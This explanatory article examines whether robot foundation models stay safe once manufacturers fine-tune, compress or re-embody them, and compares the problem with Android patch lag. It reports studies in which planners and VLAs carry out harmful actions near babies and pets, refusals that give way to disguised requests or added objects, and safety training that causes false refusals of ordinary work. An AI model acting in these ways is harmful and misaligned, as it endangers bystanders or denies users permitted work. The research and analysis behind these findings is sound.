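# Who keeps a robot foundation model safe after manufacturers modify it

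## How one model comes to run many companies' robots

A robot foundation model is a large machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that companies can adapt to control many kinds of robot. Most robots at work today don't use one. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes machines that follow a fixed program or a human operator's remote control through a narrow sequence of tasks, with skills that transfer poorly from one body to another. With a foundation model, one company does the expensive training on images, text, video and recordings of movement, and other companies retrain the result on a small amount of data from their own machines. Suppliers include Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and the chip company NVIDIA. In The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google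 DeepMind, describes the aim as building "the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot".

### From camera image to motor command

The central component is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint state and outputs motor commands. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, released in April 2026, makes a convenient example because the company has published its design. The model has about three billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It works in a loop, which NVIDIA (2026) describes roughly as follows:

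1. The robot's software collects the current camera images, a written instruction, and the position and velocity of each joint.
2. A vision-language model inside the VLA converts the images and the instruction into tokens, the numerical units that such models process. From these it produces "action tokens", a coarse encoding of what the robot should do next. Any splitting of the task into subtasks happens at this stage.
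3. A second network, a diffusion transformer with 32 layers, combines the action tokens with the joint readings. It starts from random numbers and removes the noise in a few passes (NVIDIA measures the model's speed at four) until a usable movement remains.
4. The output is a list of numbers, one for each degree of freedom, meaning each independent way the robot can move. A hand with 22 degrees of freedom needs 22 numbers at every moment.
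5. The robot makes the movement, the cameras take new images, and the loop starts again.

The numbers in step 4 only have meaning for a particular embodiment, which is a robot body with its own shape, mass, joints, hands and sensors. The same numbers would send two different arms to different places, so whoever adapts the model has to define what each input and output stands for. In NVIDIA's *Policy Post-Training (GR00T N1.7)*, the configuration for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid has five groups of state readings and seven groups of actions. The model also has to predict the same number of future movements at once in training and in use.

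A VLA on its own carries out fairly short tasks. For longer jobs, developers add an embodied reasoning model, which is a vision-language model that plans the task and calls a VLA or other tools to carry it out. Google DeepMind's is Gemini Robotics ER 2. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that a developer declares the VLA, a navigation program or any other function as a tool and streams video, audio or text to the planner. The planner outputs text, including calls to those tools, so it can move the robot only through the tools the developer has declared. It also has to judge from the video when one step has finished and the next can start. When Google's evaluators had it sort video frames into five bands of task progress, it chose the right band 57.4% of the time. It did much better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee,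 with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second.

A low-level controller sits below the VLA. It is conventional software that turns requested movements into signals for the motors. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a short document setting out the model's uses and limits, lists the controller's jobs as collision-free motion planning, balance and force control.

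In a pilot with Mercedes-Benz, the planner, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow while Google's newest VLA moved the hands and arms of the Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. Google reported a 96% success rate for the pick-and-pack operations, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

### The companies between the model and the user

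The model supplier trains and releases the base model, meaning the model before anyone else changes it. The robot maker adapts it and sells a robot under its own name. An integrator then installs the robot at a workplace and sets its task, tools and surroundings, and the user runs it from day to day. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a car manufacturer with its own automation department may be both integrator and user.

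Each company adds something that the previous one could not fully test. The supplier may never have had the maker's gripper in its laboratory, and the maker cannot know whether an integrator will set up the arm to stack cardboard boxes or carry bottles of acid. The companies may also be in different countries. NVIDIA validated N1.7 on the Unitree G1 and the AgiBot Genie 1, both Chinese robots. When Gemini Robotics 2 came out in July 2026, The Next Web noted that the United States had just moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, and that many of the robots that might run Google's software come from China.

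Robot makers adapt a base model mainly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. An operator typically steers the new robot through a task while software records images, joint readings and movements. The training program then adjusts the model's weights until its outputs come close to what the operator did. NVIDIA publishes the script for this, and its sample command for N1.7 runs 2,000 training steps on a single graphics processor. Other companies have built on NVIDIA's script. Seeed Studio's *Fine-tune GR00T N1.7 for reBot Arm and Deploy on Jetson Thor* shows owners of a small robot arm how to train the model for 10,000 steps on recordings of test-tube handling and then run it on NVIDIA's onboard computer for robots.

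Google's smallest VLA, On-Device 2, needs even less. Parada says a new two-armed robot typically needs fewer than 200 examples and a few hours. But a robot that adapts quickly can still be unreliable. By Google DeepMind's own figures, On-Device 2's success rate rose with more hours per task, from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101, a low-cost arm, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a Dexmate robot. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%, respectively. The newer model therefore learns to control a new robot much faster, but it still failed in nearly half of its attempts on the SO101.

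### Three ways to deliver a model

How much a supplier can do after release depends on where the model runs. The first option is to keep it on the supplier's own servers and answer requests over a network. Google does this with ER 2, which developers can call through the Gemini API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to the model. Every image and instruction for the model passes through Google's machines, so Google can in principle monitor use, block a customer or replace the model for everyone at once. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* (2026) lists the model as a preview version, and a robot maker that has tested its robot against one version relies on Google to keep that version running. Google receives only what the developer sends, which may never include the weight of the arm or the limits in its controller.

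Many robots must react too quickly to rely on a distant server, or work where there is no connection. A supplier can license a model to run on these robots' own computers, as Google does with On-Device 2, which it gives only to selected "trusted testers". The Next Web reported that more than 100 testers were working with Google. The supplier knows who has the model and can use the contract to require reporting and updates. However, it cannot see what a robot does unless the manufacturer sends records back, and a corrected version of the model takes effect only once someone installs it on the robot.

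NVIDIA has taken the most open route by letting anyone download the weights of N1.7 under a licence that allows commercial use. In its April announcement, NVIDIA calls the model fit for production use "today" in material handling, packaging and inspection, but on its developer site it describes the same early-access release as a chance to experiment and build prototypes before the full commercial release. NVIDIA cannot recall downloaded copies, though it can publish a better version and hope that robot makers switch to it.

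NVIDIA can mostly see only the modified versions of its models that other people choose to publish. The page for an older release, NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5 3B*, lists 41 fine-tuned versions and 13 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that work alongside the original ones. Such lists leave out versions that companies train privately and install in their products. Published versions can be narrow. For example, robocurve's *GR00T N1.7* is a complete copy of the model, retrained for one type of two-armed robot and three kinds of task: handling blocks, packing boxes and plugging in cables. Its description rules out use on any other robot without further fine-tuning.

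A single robot can also combine these routes. Hansen and Xu write that ER 2 can hand over movement to any VLA, so a maker could pair Google's planner, running on Google's servers, with a retrained copy of NVIDIA's VLA on the robot. Google could then update the planner overnight while the VLA stayed unchanged. The robot could run this combination even if neither supplier had ever tested the two together.

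Google's releases also show how quickly a base model gets a successor. The July family consisted of ER 2, open to developers; Gemini Robotics 2, a large VLA for early-access partners; and On-Device 2. A little over three months later, on 10 November 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced a new large VLA with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) adds faster learning to the list. The new model took over the role of the July VLA, and the structure of planner, large VLA and on-device VLA stayed the same. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* still directs people who want to test the models to a waitlist. A partner that had spent the autumn adapting the July model thus had to choose between keeping a version it had tested and starting again with one that Google describes as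 safer.

### Two kinds of safety

In this field, "safer" can refer to semantic safety or functional safety. Semantic safety means recognising from meaning and context that an instruction or action is dangerous, and declining or stopping, as when a robot declines to put a plastic bowl on a lit hob. Functional safety means engineered protection, such as force limits and emergency stops, with a demonstrated low failure rate. A force limit caps how hard the arm can push, whatever the model outputs, and needs no information about bowls or hobs.

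Developers measure semantic safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* uses generated images and videos in which a safe scene turns unsafe, and tests whether a model detects the risk and triggers an intervention. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google released with the July models, tests among other things whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The November release included ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests how models respond to instructions that disguise an unsafe request as a routine task. Google reported that ER 2 resisted 82% of such "jailbreaks" and a newer model 99.5%, though EconoTimes points out that Google did not present the higher figure as a score on the new benchmark. A model that resists 99.5% of attempts would still let through one in 200, and the figure covers only the kinds of attempt that the testers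 thought to include. An engineer who claims functional safety must instead show how rarely the protection itself fails, for instance when a wire breaks or a sensor stops working.

Where people and robots share a space, a stop triggered by a trained model is easy to confuse with the protective stop on an industrial machine. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. That stop depended on the model's reading of a video feed. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written for the earlier version 1.5, describes the same kind of stopping as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

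Google DeepMind recommends several layers of safety: an embodied reasoning model for semantic safety, a low-level controller for collisions and forces, and functional safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. In practice, different companies provide these layers. The model supplier mostly provides semantic safety, through the model's weights, while the robot maker and the integrator provide the force limits, emergency stop and fence. NVIDIA likewise leaves users to add guardrails (components or trained behaviours that block unsafe inputs or actions), according to its *Safety & Security* for the earlier GR00T N1.6.

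The recommended safety layers do not always suit the way the models are delivered. On-Device 2 is meant for robots without a reliable connection, but ER 2, the planner that would supply their semantic safety, is provided through Google's servers. The maker of an offline robot would have to find a planner that runs locally or do without that layer. Google's own safety tests of On-Device 2 used particular robot bodies, mainly stationary ones with two arms, and measured such things as collision rates and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Those tests do not cover a manufacturer's use of the model on a wheeled robot.

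A robot's model may pass through several companies, which raises the question of who keeps the robot safe. A supplier may train the model to stop when a person comes close, a robot maker may retrain it for a new arm, and an integrator may fit that arm with a blade. Someone has to find out whether the robot still stops, get a fix to it if it doesn't, and pay for the harm if the fix never arrives. Android phones have a similar arrangement. Google released one operating system, hundreds of manufacturers altered it and sold it in devices under their own names, and fixes often reached those devices late or never. Researchers have measured these delays. The comparison is imperfect because an unpatched robot, unlike a phone, can strike someone nearby, and because fine-tuning can shift millions of weights at once, whereas phone manufacturers edited code that engineers could read and compare line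 by line.

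## What a modification changes and whether safety survives it

For a robot foundation model, a modification is any change after release to the weights, the software around them, the robot's body or its surroundings that can alter what the robot does. Fine-tuning is the most obvious kind, but an integrator who leaves the weights alone and bolts on a heavier gripper has modified the robot too. Legal definitions are narrower, because they ask whether a change is large enough to shift responsibility. The kinds of modification differ in which safety property they can disturb:

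| Modification | What changes | Safety property at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Semantic safety: the robot may carry out dangerous instructions that it used to decline or could not manage |
| Compression to fit the robot's computer | The precision of the weights, and often the model's speed | Accuracy of movement, and the delay before the robot reacts |
| New embodiment | Mass, reach, joints, hands and sensors | Functional safety: contact force, stopping distance and balance |
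| Swapped planner or prompt | The component that interprets the instruction | Semantic safety: which tasks the robot declines |
| Changed controller | How the motors carry out a requested movement | Functional safety: force and speed limits, collision avoidance |
| New place of use | The people, objects and tasks around the robot | Both: unfamiliar hazards, and different ways to hit or trap someone |

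### Modifications other than fine-tuning and a new body

Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits in the memory of the robot's computer. The number of bits doesn't reliably predict how well the model performs. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models and their training, the open vision-language-action model OpenVLA succeeded in 71.3% of real-robot trials at 16 bits, 71.9% at 4 bits and 58.1% at 8 bits. With 80 trials per version, even the drop at 8 bits could partly be chance.

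Compression may also affect safety by slowing a model's reactions. In *LoopQ* (2026), a benchmark of compressed VLAs, the compressed models needed a half to a third of the memory of the 16-bit versions but took 1.06 to 1.58 times as long to run on standard software libraries. If the 16-bit version takes a tenth of a second to react to a new camera image, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel almost 3 cm further before responding when controlled by the slowest compressed model.

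When a model is compressed to only 2 bits per weight, its errors can compound. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) explains that the compressed model moves the robot slightly differently, which takes it to a position the original model would not have reached. The compressed model is less accurate there, so the next movement strays further. *ActQuant* (2026), which presents another compression method, says it does not claim that the compressed model can simply replace the original when conditions change, and that robots running it still need supervision, geofencing and emergency-stop hardware. All these results concern how well or how fast a robot performs a task, and none shows whether a compressed model still stops for a hazard.

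The effect of swapping the planner on semantic safety is much better documented. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 vision-language models as planners for the same simulated robot arm, with the same movement commands and the same 91 hazardous household scenes. None of the tasks could be completed safely, so the robot could avoid harm only by not doing them. In one scene, the robot was told to close a microwave door with a cat in its path. The robot caused harm in 23.8% of episodes with Google's Gemini 4 Argon as planner and in 69.6% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

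That difference matters to the maker of an offline robot, who may need a planner with open weights. Of the five open-weight planners in the study, three failed at more than 80% of the hazardous tasks, which kept harm low but would make them poor planners for any job. The other two caused harm in over two-thirds of episodes. Harm across the 12 models fell from 37.4% to 30.4% when Chang and colleagues added a reminder to the prompt that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings. A robot maker who shortened the prompt to save time could lose such a benefit without changing any weights.

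Changing a robot's controller can change the force of its contact with a person. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) presents a controller that makes an arm respond to a push as if it had less mass, so the arm can move faster within the same force limit. If an integrator later installed a conventional controller and kept the higher speed, the arm could exceed that limit even though the model and the body were unchanged.

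Moving a robot to a new place changes the mix of hazards. Across the 12 planners, Chang and colleagues recorded harm in an average of 8.6% of episodes with electrical hazards and 61.1% of episodes with poisoning hazards, such as a medicine bottle within a child's reach. The electrical figure was low partly because the robot struggled to get a tool into a socket. A planner that performs well in a workshop may therefore do badly in a home. Small changes to a scene can matter too. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) took 846 refusals by Google's planner ER 2 and added everyday objects, one at a time, to photographs of the scene. In 20.2% of these cases, at least one of the objects made the planner stop refusing.

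### The inheritance argument

No robot maker can repeat everything that a model supplier has tested, so makers have a practical reason to rely on the supplier's results. Their reasoning amounts to an inheritance argument, in which a robot built on a tested model is itself safe. It needs three premises:

1. The supplier tested the base model and found it safe.
2. Fine-tuning on harmless demonstrations preserves the behaviour that the supplier tested.
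3. On a new body, the same outputs have the same physical effects.

Engineers reason this way about many components. A motor keeps its rated maximum torque in any machine because installing it does not change the motor. But manufacturers normally retrain a VLA when they install it, often for a robot body that the supplier never tested.

If one of the premises fails, the robot may still be safe, but its maker cannot use the supplier's tests as evidence of that and has to find other evidence.

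### What tests of the base model show

Suppliers test their models, but a model can pass a written test and still cause harm when it controls a robot. Chang and colleagues showed each of 12 planners a scene and asked whether carrying out the instruction would pose a safety risk. Ten answered yes for more than 87% of the hazardous instructions. When the same planners controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. In about half of the harmful episodes, the planner never mentioned the victim or the hazard in its working notes.

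The written test would also have misled a buyer choosing between planners. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated 90.5% of the hazardous instructions as risky, slightly more than Gemini 4 Argon at 87.9%, but caused almost three times as much harm. Several published benchmarks, including the original ASIMOV, grade written answers.

A VLA may have no refusals to pass on to a modified version. It outputs only movements, and it learns by imitating demonstrations of tasks, so nothing in its training teaches it to decline a command it can carry out. Chang and colleagues counted staying still as the closest thing to a refusal. Of the five existing VLAs they tested, only OpenVLA ever stayed still, in 4.4% of hazardous episodes. It also failed every harmless control task, so there is little reason to interpret its stillness as caution.

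A supplier can therefore truthfully claim to have tested a VLA even if the tests reveal little about semantic safety. Google DeepMind's safety tests of On-Device 2 mainly measured how well a robot moves, so a robot that smoothly and accurately placed a tissue box on a lit burner would do well on such tests. The model card doesn't include the test results.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Concern that harmless training can make a model less safe began with language models. In 2023 Qi and colleagues warned in the title of a paper that fine-tuning compromises these models' safety "even when users do not intend to". Several groups have since reported the same effect. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which cites Qi and colleagues among others, fine-tuning on only 100 harmless samples can severely degrade a model's safety. A toxicity filter offers no protection,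 because the samples contain nothing toxic.

Some harmless training examples reduce a model's safety more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes 2024 work in which He and colleagues selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones, either in the model's internal representations or in how they would change its weights. Training on those examples made the model less safe, though someone reviewing the dataset would have had no obvious reason to remove them.

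Robot planners process images as well as text, so results from chatbots may not carry over exactly. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) studies a model that handles both. The experiment shows how far the effects of a narrow dataset can spread, but it does not directly test the premise about harmless demonstrations because its training data was deliberately harmful.

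Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that answers questions about images, with one pass through 1,500 samples that paired photographs of faces with racially stereotyped answers. They then asked it about 250 unrelated everyday pictures. A second AI model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, meaning harmful or prejudiced content, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The score rose from 1.37 for the original model to 70.71 after fine-tuning.

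Gulati and Raval trained the model through adapters, and larger adapters did more damage. With the smallest adapter, the model scored 39.12 on pictures and 1.19 on 150 text-only questions, where a higher score is worse. A robot maker who tested it only with written questions would have seen almost no sign of the damage.

They also report a score of 39.12 for a mixture with only 10% harmful data. The smallest adapter, tested in a different experiment, has exactly the same score and margin of error. One of the two figures may be a copying error, so the result for the 10% mixture needs confirmation.

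Repair was only partly successful. Another round of fine-tuning, on about 2,000 harmless samples from an unrelated domain, lowered the score from 70.71 to 40.79. The researchers also tried steering, which leaves the weights alone and subtracts a pattern associated with misaligned answers from the model's internal activity while it runs. The best score with steering was 50.36, but steering at the same strength in a different layer left the score at 69.09. The study covers a single small model, which wrote answers and never controlled a robot.

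*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically fine-tune VLAs on demonstrations from many sources, some of which nobody may have vetted. Few robot makers would knowingly train on racist captions, but unvetted data could include them.

In one of two studies of robots that learned only from harmless demonstrations, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned three VLAs on scripted examples in which hands, babies and pets appeared only with harmless objects. In hazardous scenes, the share of episodes with harm rose from 19.0% to 34.6% for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, from 2.0% to 13.8% for its predecessor π0, and from 1.1% to 11.0% for OpenVLA. The fine-tuned models also completed more of the harmless control tasks. Chang and colleagues say that their VLA results reflect capability more than safety. The base models did little harm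 mainly because they could rarely carry out the instructions.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) separated skill from judgement more cleanly. They paired harmless tasks with hazardous ones that need nearly the same movement, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a hob. They fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of the harmless tasks only. As training went on, the models got better at both kinds of task. By the end, π0 completed 36% of the harmless tasks in simulation and 33% of the hazardous ones.

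Counting only completed hazards understates the danger, because a robot can carry out most of a harmful action and then drop the object. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the robot reached the point just before the damage became irreversible. π0 reached that point in 61% of the hazardous trials, almost twice as often as it completed the hazard.

They repeated the test on a real Franka Panda arm, with 100 trials per instruction and a soft mannequin in place of a child. After training on harmless demonstrations, π0 completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. When the task was to hand something to the baby, it succeeded in 89% of harmless trials and 82% of hazardous ones. The simulation experiment compared early and late stages of the same training, so it does not show that any model stopped refusing tasks it had once refused.

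The chatbot and robot studies point to different problems. Fine-tuning can remove a language model's refusals, whereas a VLA can gain skills without learning when not to use them, even if fine-tuning erases nothing. Either problem undermines the inheritance argument. If a supplier measured a low rate of harm on a base model that failed at most tasks, that rate no longer applies once a robot maker has trained the model to succeed.

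Fine-tuning may also erase information about harmful intent inside a VLA. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) studied two families of models in one simulated kitchen and found that harmful intent was harder to detect from the models' internal activity after robot training than before.

Developers often retrain only part of the model, which limits how much they can overwrite. When robocurve adapted GR00T N1.7 to a two-armed robot, it followed NVIDIA's recipe: it froze the vision-language part and retrained the network that produces movements, along with the layer connecting the two. Freezing the vision-language part preserves what it has learned, but the retrained network still determines how the robot moves, and the frozen part cannot stop it.

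robocurve's testing also shows how little a developer may know about a modified model at the time of release. It compared the movements that the model predicted with the recorded movements in one set of demonstrations that it had kept out of training. It reported no success rates from a simulator or a real robot. Its instructions rule out unattended use, and also use near people without a hardware emergency stop and enforced limits on workspace and torque.

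Nearly all the evidence on fine-tuning comes from text or simulation. The chatbot studies and Gulati and Raval's experiment graded written answers. Chang and colleagues used a simulator that didn't model heat or breakage, and counted harm when objects reached a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. Only Chen and colleagues used a physical robot, a single arm tested on five types of task. None of these studies took a commercial robot model with published safety results, fine-tuned it for a product and then repeated the supplier's tests. That experiment would provide much stronger evidence on the inheritance argument than another simulation.

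### Training methods that add safety

Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy. They mixed the harmless demonstrations with an equal number of refusals, in which the arm moves towards the workspace and then returns to a safe position before it can do damage. On the real arm, this cut the rate of completed hazards from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on the harmless tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%. The software generated the refusals automatically, so nobody had to demonstrate them by guiding a robot.

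In simulation, the method cut the share of hazards π0 completed from 33% to 4%. Most of the remaining failures involved pairs of tasks that looked and sounded alike, such as handing a safe or a dangerous object to a baby. The models apparently learned to recognise certain scenes and phrases more than the reason for refusing. The refusals and the tests also came from the same paired-scenario design, so a result of 0.4% is weak evidence of how the models handle hazards outside it.

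Demonstrations of careful movement do not appear to teach robots to refuse harmful tasks. The LIBERO-Safety benchmark includes 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, according to *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026). Chang and colleagues also tested LIBERO-Safety's safety-trained version of π0.5, which caused harm in 20.9% of hazardous episodes, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary version. A robot can learn to avoid knocking things over and still put medicine next to a baby. *ROBOSHACKLES* offers training data that uses camera images from real robots to teach models to reject malicious instructions and avoid both direct injury and indirect hazards.

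Another approach changes how the model learns from trial and error. In *ShieldVLA* (2026), a second network estimates from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training rewards progress on the task until the robot is close to losing that ability, then rewards getting back to safety. Compared with SafeVLA, an earlier method, ShieldVLA reduced the cumulative score for unsafe behaviour by an average of 57% across five benchmarks and raised the task success rate by 0.13.

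Safety training can make a model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports on models that point to an object or place in an image, which a robot can then act on. Safety training made them refuse harmful requests more often, but on a separate benchmark the share of harmless requests they refused also rose, from 15.3% to 24.7%. After training, the model refused 97.2% of requests to point out something that would harm a person, but only 64.0% when the target was property and 59.0% when it was the robot itself. Earlier methods caused far more false refusals, and one led a similar model to refuse 95% of the harmless requests. A factory would soon switch off a robot that refused so much ordinary work, or remove the training that caused it.

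All these methods require the robot maker to add something to ordinary fine-tuning, whether refusal examples or a safety network, and then measure the result on its own robot. They give good reason to think a modified robot can be safe. But they do not support the premise that harmless demonstrations preserve safety on their own, because any safety these methods produce comes from this extra work.

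### The same command on a heavier robot

The remaining premise is that the same outputs have the same physical effects on a new body. A simple calculation shows how it can fail. Engineers estimate the force of a collision with ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It treats the robot and the person as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents the person's soft tissue. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the derivation:

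1. A robot with effective mass m_R hits a body part with effective mass m_H at speed v. Effective mass is the mass that takes part in the collision. For a person's forearm it is 2 kg, more than the forearm weighs, because the upper arm and shoulder move as well.
2. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Since momentum is conserved, that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
3. By then the two masses together have lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.
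4. The tissue has absorbed that energy, and a spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two amounts equal gives F = v√(μk).

For the robot, the specification uses m_R = M/2 + payload, where M is the total mass of the moving parts. The payload includes the gripper as well as whatever it holds. For the chest, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a maximum force of 140 newtons (N). That maximum applies to sustained contact. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much, which gives 280 N. Applying the formula to two robots that both move at 0.5 metres per second gives:

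| | Light arm | Heavier body |
|---|---|---|
| Moving mass, M | 20 kg | 60 kg |
| Payload | 2 kg | 10 kg |
| Effective mass, m_R | 12 kg | 40 kg |
| Combined mass, μ | 9.2 kg | 20 kg |
| Force on the chest at 0.5 m/s | 240 N | 354 N |
| Limit for a brief contact | 280 N | 280 N |
| Highest speed within the limit | 0.58 m/s | 0.39 m/s |

The same command is acceptable on the light arm but exceeds the limit by about a quarter on the heavier body. The model cannot directly distinguish the two bodies because its usual inputs don't include the robot's weight.

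An integrator can cause the same failure without changing the robot itself. If the light arm gets a bigger gripper and a heavier workpiece that together add 7 kg, the force on the chest rises from 240 N to 284 N. Where the robot is used also matters, because it affects which part of the body the robot is likely to hit. The two robots in the table would hit a hand with almost the same force, 104 N and 105 N, because a hand's effective mass is only 0.6 kg. Extra mass makes a difference mainly when the robot hits a heavier part of the body, such as the torso.

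The calculation assumes that the person can move away from the blow. Someone with their back to a wall cannot, so all of the robot's energy goes into compressing the tissue. Then μ equals m_R, and the forces rise to 274 N for the light arm and 500 N for the heavier body. If the robot keeps pushing, the lower limit of 140 N applies. Zanella and colleagues note that the formula in the specification does not explicitly cover a trapped person, and they recommend the stricter calculation wherever someone could be trapped.

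They also describe other weaknesses. A robot's effective mass depends on its pose and direction of movement. The rule that estimates it as half the moving mass plus the payload often gives too high a figure, but in some poses the figure is too low, which lets the robot move too fast. The force limits assume a contact area of about one square centimetre, so a narrow tool can injure someone at a force that would be acceptable for a rounded arm. The limits are also based partly on pain tests with 100 healthy adults, so they are a doubtful guide for a robot in a home with small children.

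Partly because of these difficulties, the 2025 revision of the industrial standard ISO 10218-2 treats only a complete application as collaborative, never a robot alone. A base model is even further from a complete application than a robot is, since it has no mass or gripper until someone installs it.

Google DeepMind's model card for On-Device 2 excludes the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control from its scope, and lists difficulty in controlling robots with many degrees of freedom as a known limitation. A wheeled base adds its speed to the arm's, and a humanoid can fall on someone, which the collision formula does not describe.

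Functional safety can compensate for some of this. A speed limit of 0.39 metres per second in the heavier robot's controller would keep a brief blow to the chest within 280 N if the person is free to move. Setting that limit correctly requires knowing the robot's mass, its payload and the layout of the workplace, and the model supplier usually knows none of these.

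## Why Android fixes stopped before they reached phones

Robot foundation models are too new for anyone to know how often a supplier's fix reaches robots whose makers have retrained the model. Android has a much longer record, and more than 3 billion active products are based on its open-source code, according to *Predicting Likely-Vulnerable Code Changes* (Yim, 2024).

Fragmentation means that devices built on one platform run many separately altered versions of it. *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) reports that between July 2011 and July 2015, Google released 28 versions of Android that reached more than 1% of the phones in the study. The phones in the study ran 1,270 distinct versions, or about 45 for each of Google's.

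Patch lag is the time from when a fix exists at its source to when it runs on a device in use. Some studies measure from when a programmer publishes the corrected code, and others from when Google announces it. Some stop measuring when a manufacturer builds an update, which may be weeks before anyone installs it. An average over repaired phones leaves out the worst cases, which are the phones that never get the fix.

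### The route from Linux to a phone

Android's core, the kernel, comes from the open-source Linux project. A fix for a flaw in Linux travels to a phone roughly as follows:

1. Linux developers publish the corrected code and copy it into the older, long-term versions of Linux that Android uses.
2. Google merges those versions into its own Android kernel. It does the same for other outside projects, of which Android contained 176 in 2015. A Linux release then took an average of 137 days to appear in a version of Android, and a release of the encryption library OpenSSL took 120.
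3. The chip maker supplies the drivers, which connect Android to the hardware, and the firmware that runs on the chips themselves. If the fix affects either, the chip maker has to provide a new version.
4. The phone manufacturer works out which of its models have the flaw, merges the fix into its own altered Android, adds the chip maker's files and tests the result.
5. The network operator may ask for changes and run its own tests before releasing the update. Some manufacturers skip this step and send updates straight to the phone.
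6. The user downloads the update and restarts the phone, which needs enough charge and free storage.

The phones in the Cambridge data came from 301 manufacturers and used 1,460 networks, so different companies had to repeat the later steps many times for the same fix. By contrast, Microsoft sends Windows fixes directly to users, and Apple can do the same even when a fix comes from an outside project, as Thomas points out in *Security metrics for computer systems*.

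Chip makers are hard to replace in this sequence. Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy (2024) report in *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* that Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and Unisoc cover 99% of the market for smartphone chipsets, the sets of processors that run a phone's software, graphics and radio. They matched 3,676 chipset flaws to 6,866 phone models and found that a single flaw often affects hundreds or thousands of models. Chip makers also carry flaws from one generation of chips to the next.

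### The Cambridge measurements

Thomas and colleagues used data from 20,400 devices running Device Analyzer, an app that volunteers installed from Google's app store. The app recorded each phone's Android version every day. They checked these versions against 11 critical vulnerabilities that affected Android phones from every manufacturer. Most of these vulnerabilities could give an attacker deep control of the phone.

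A phone counted as insecure if its Android version had a known flaw and the phone had received no update that might have fixed the flaw. If it had received such an update, it counted as "maybe secure". Leaving out the "maybe secure" phones, an average of 87.7% of devices were insecure over the four years. Phones received an average of only 1.26 updates a year.

The 87.7% figure would be lower if many of the excluded phones had received a fix. But the 11 vulnerabilities leave out flaws that a single manufacturer introduced, and the volunteers' phones ran newer versions of Android than the phones Google counted in its store. Both of these tend to lower the figure. An insecure phone was also not necessarily hacked, because an attacker still had to get malicious code onto it.

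To compare manufacturers, Thomas and colleagues combined three measurements into a score out of 10, which they named FUM:

- f is the proportion of running devices free from known critical vulnerabilities.
- u is the proportion of devices running the newest version of Android that their manufacturer has shipped on any device.
- m is the average number of known vulnerabilities that the manufacturer has not fixed on any of its devices.

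The formula is FUM = 4f + 3u + 3 × 2/(1 + e^m). The last term is 3 points when m is zero and falls towards zero as the number of unfixed flaws grows. LG scores 0.88 + 0.99 + 2.10 = 3.97, the highest of any manufacturer.

| Phones | f | u | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Nexus range | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 5.17 |
| LG | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 3.97 |
| Motorola | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 3.07 |
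| Samsung | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 2.75 |
| Sony | 0.14 | 0.19 | 1.09 | 2.63 |
| HTC | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 2.63 |
| Asus | 0.20 | 0.51 | 6.01 | 2.35 |
| Alps | 0.03 | 0.19 | 3.99 | 0.80 |
| Symphony | 0.00 | 0.08 | 5.00 | 0.30 |
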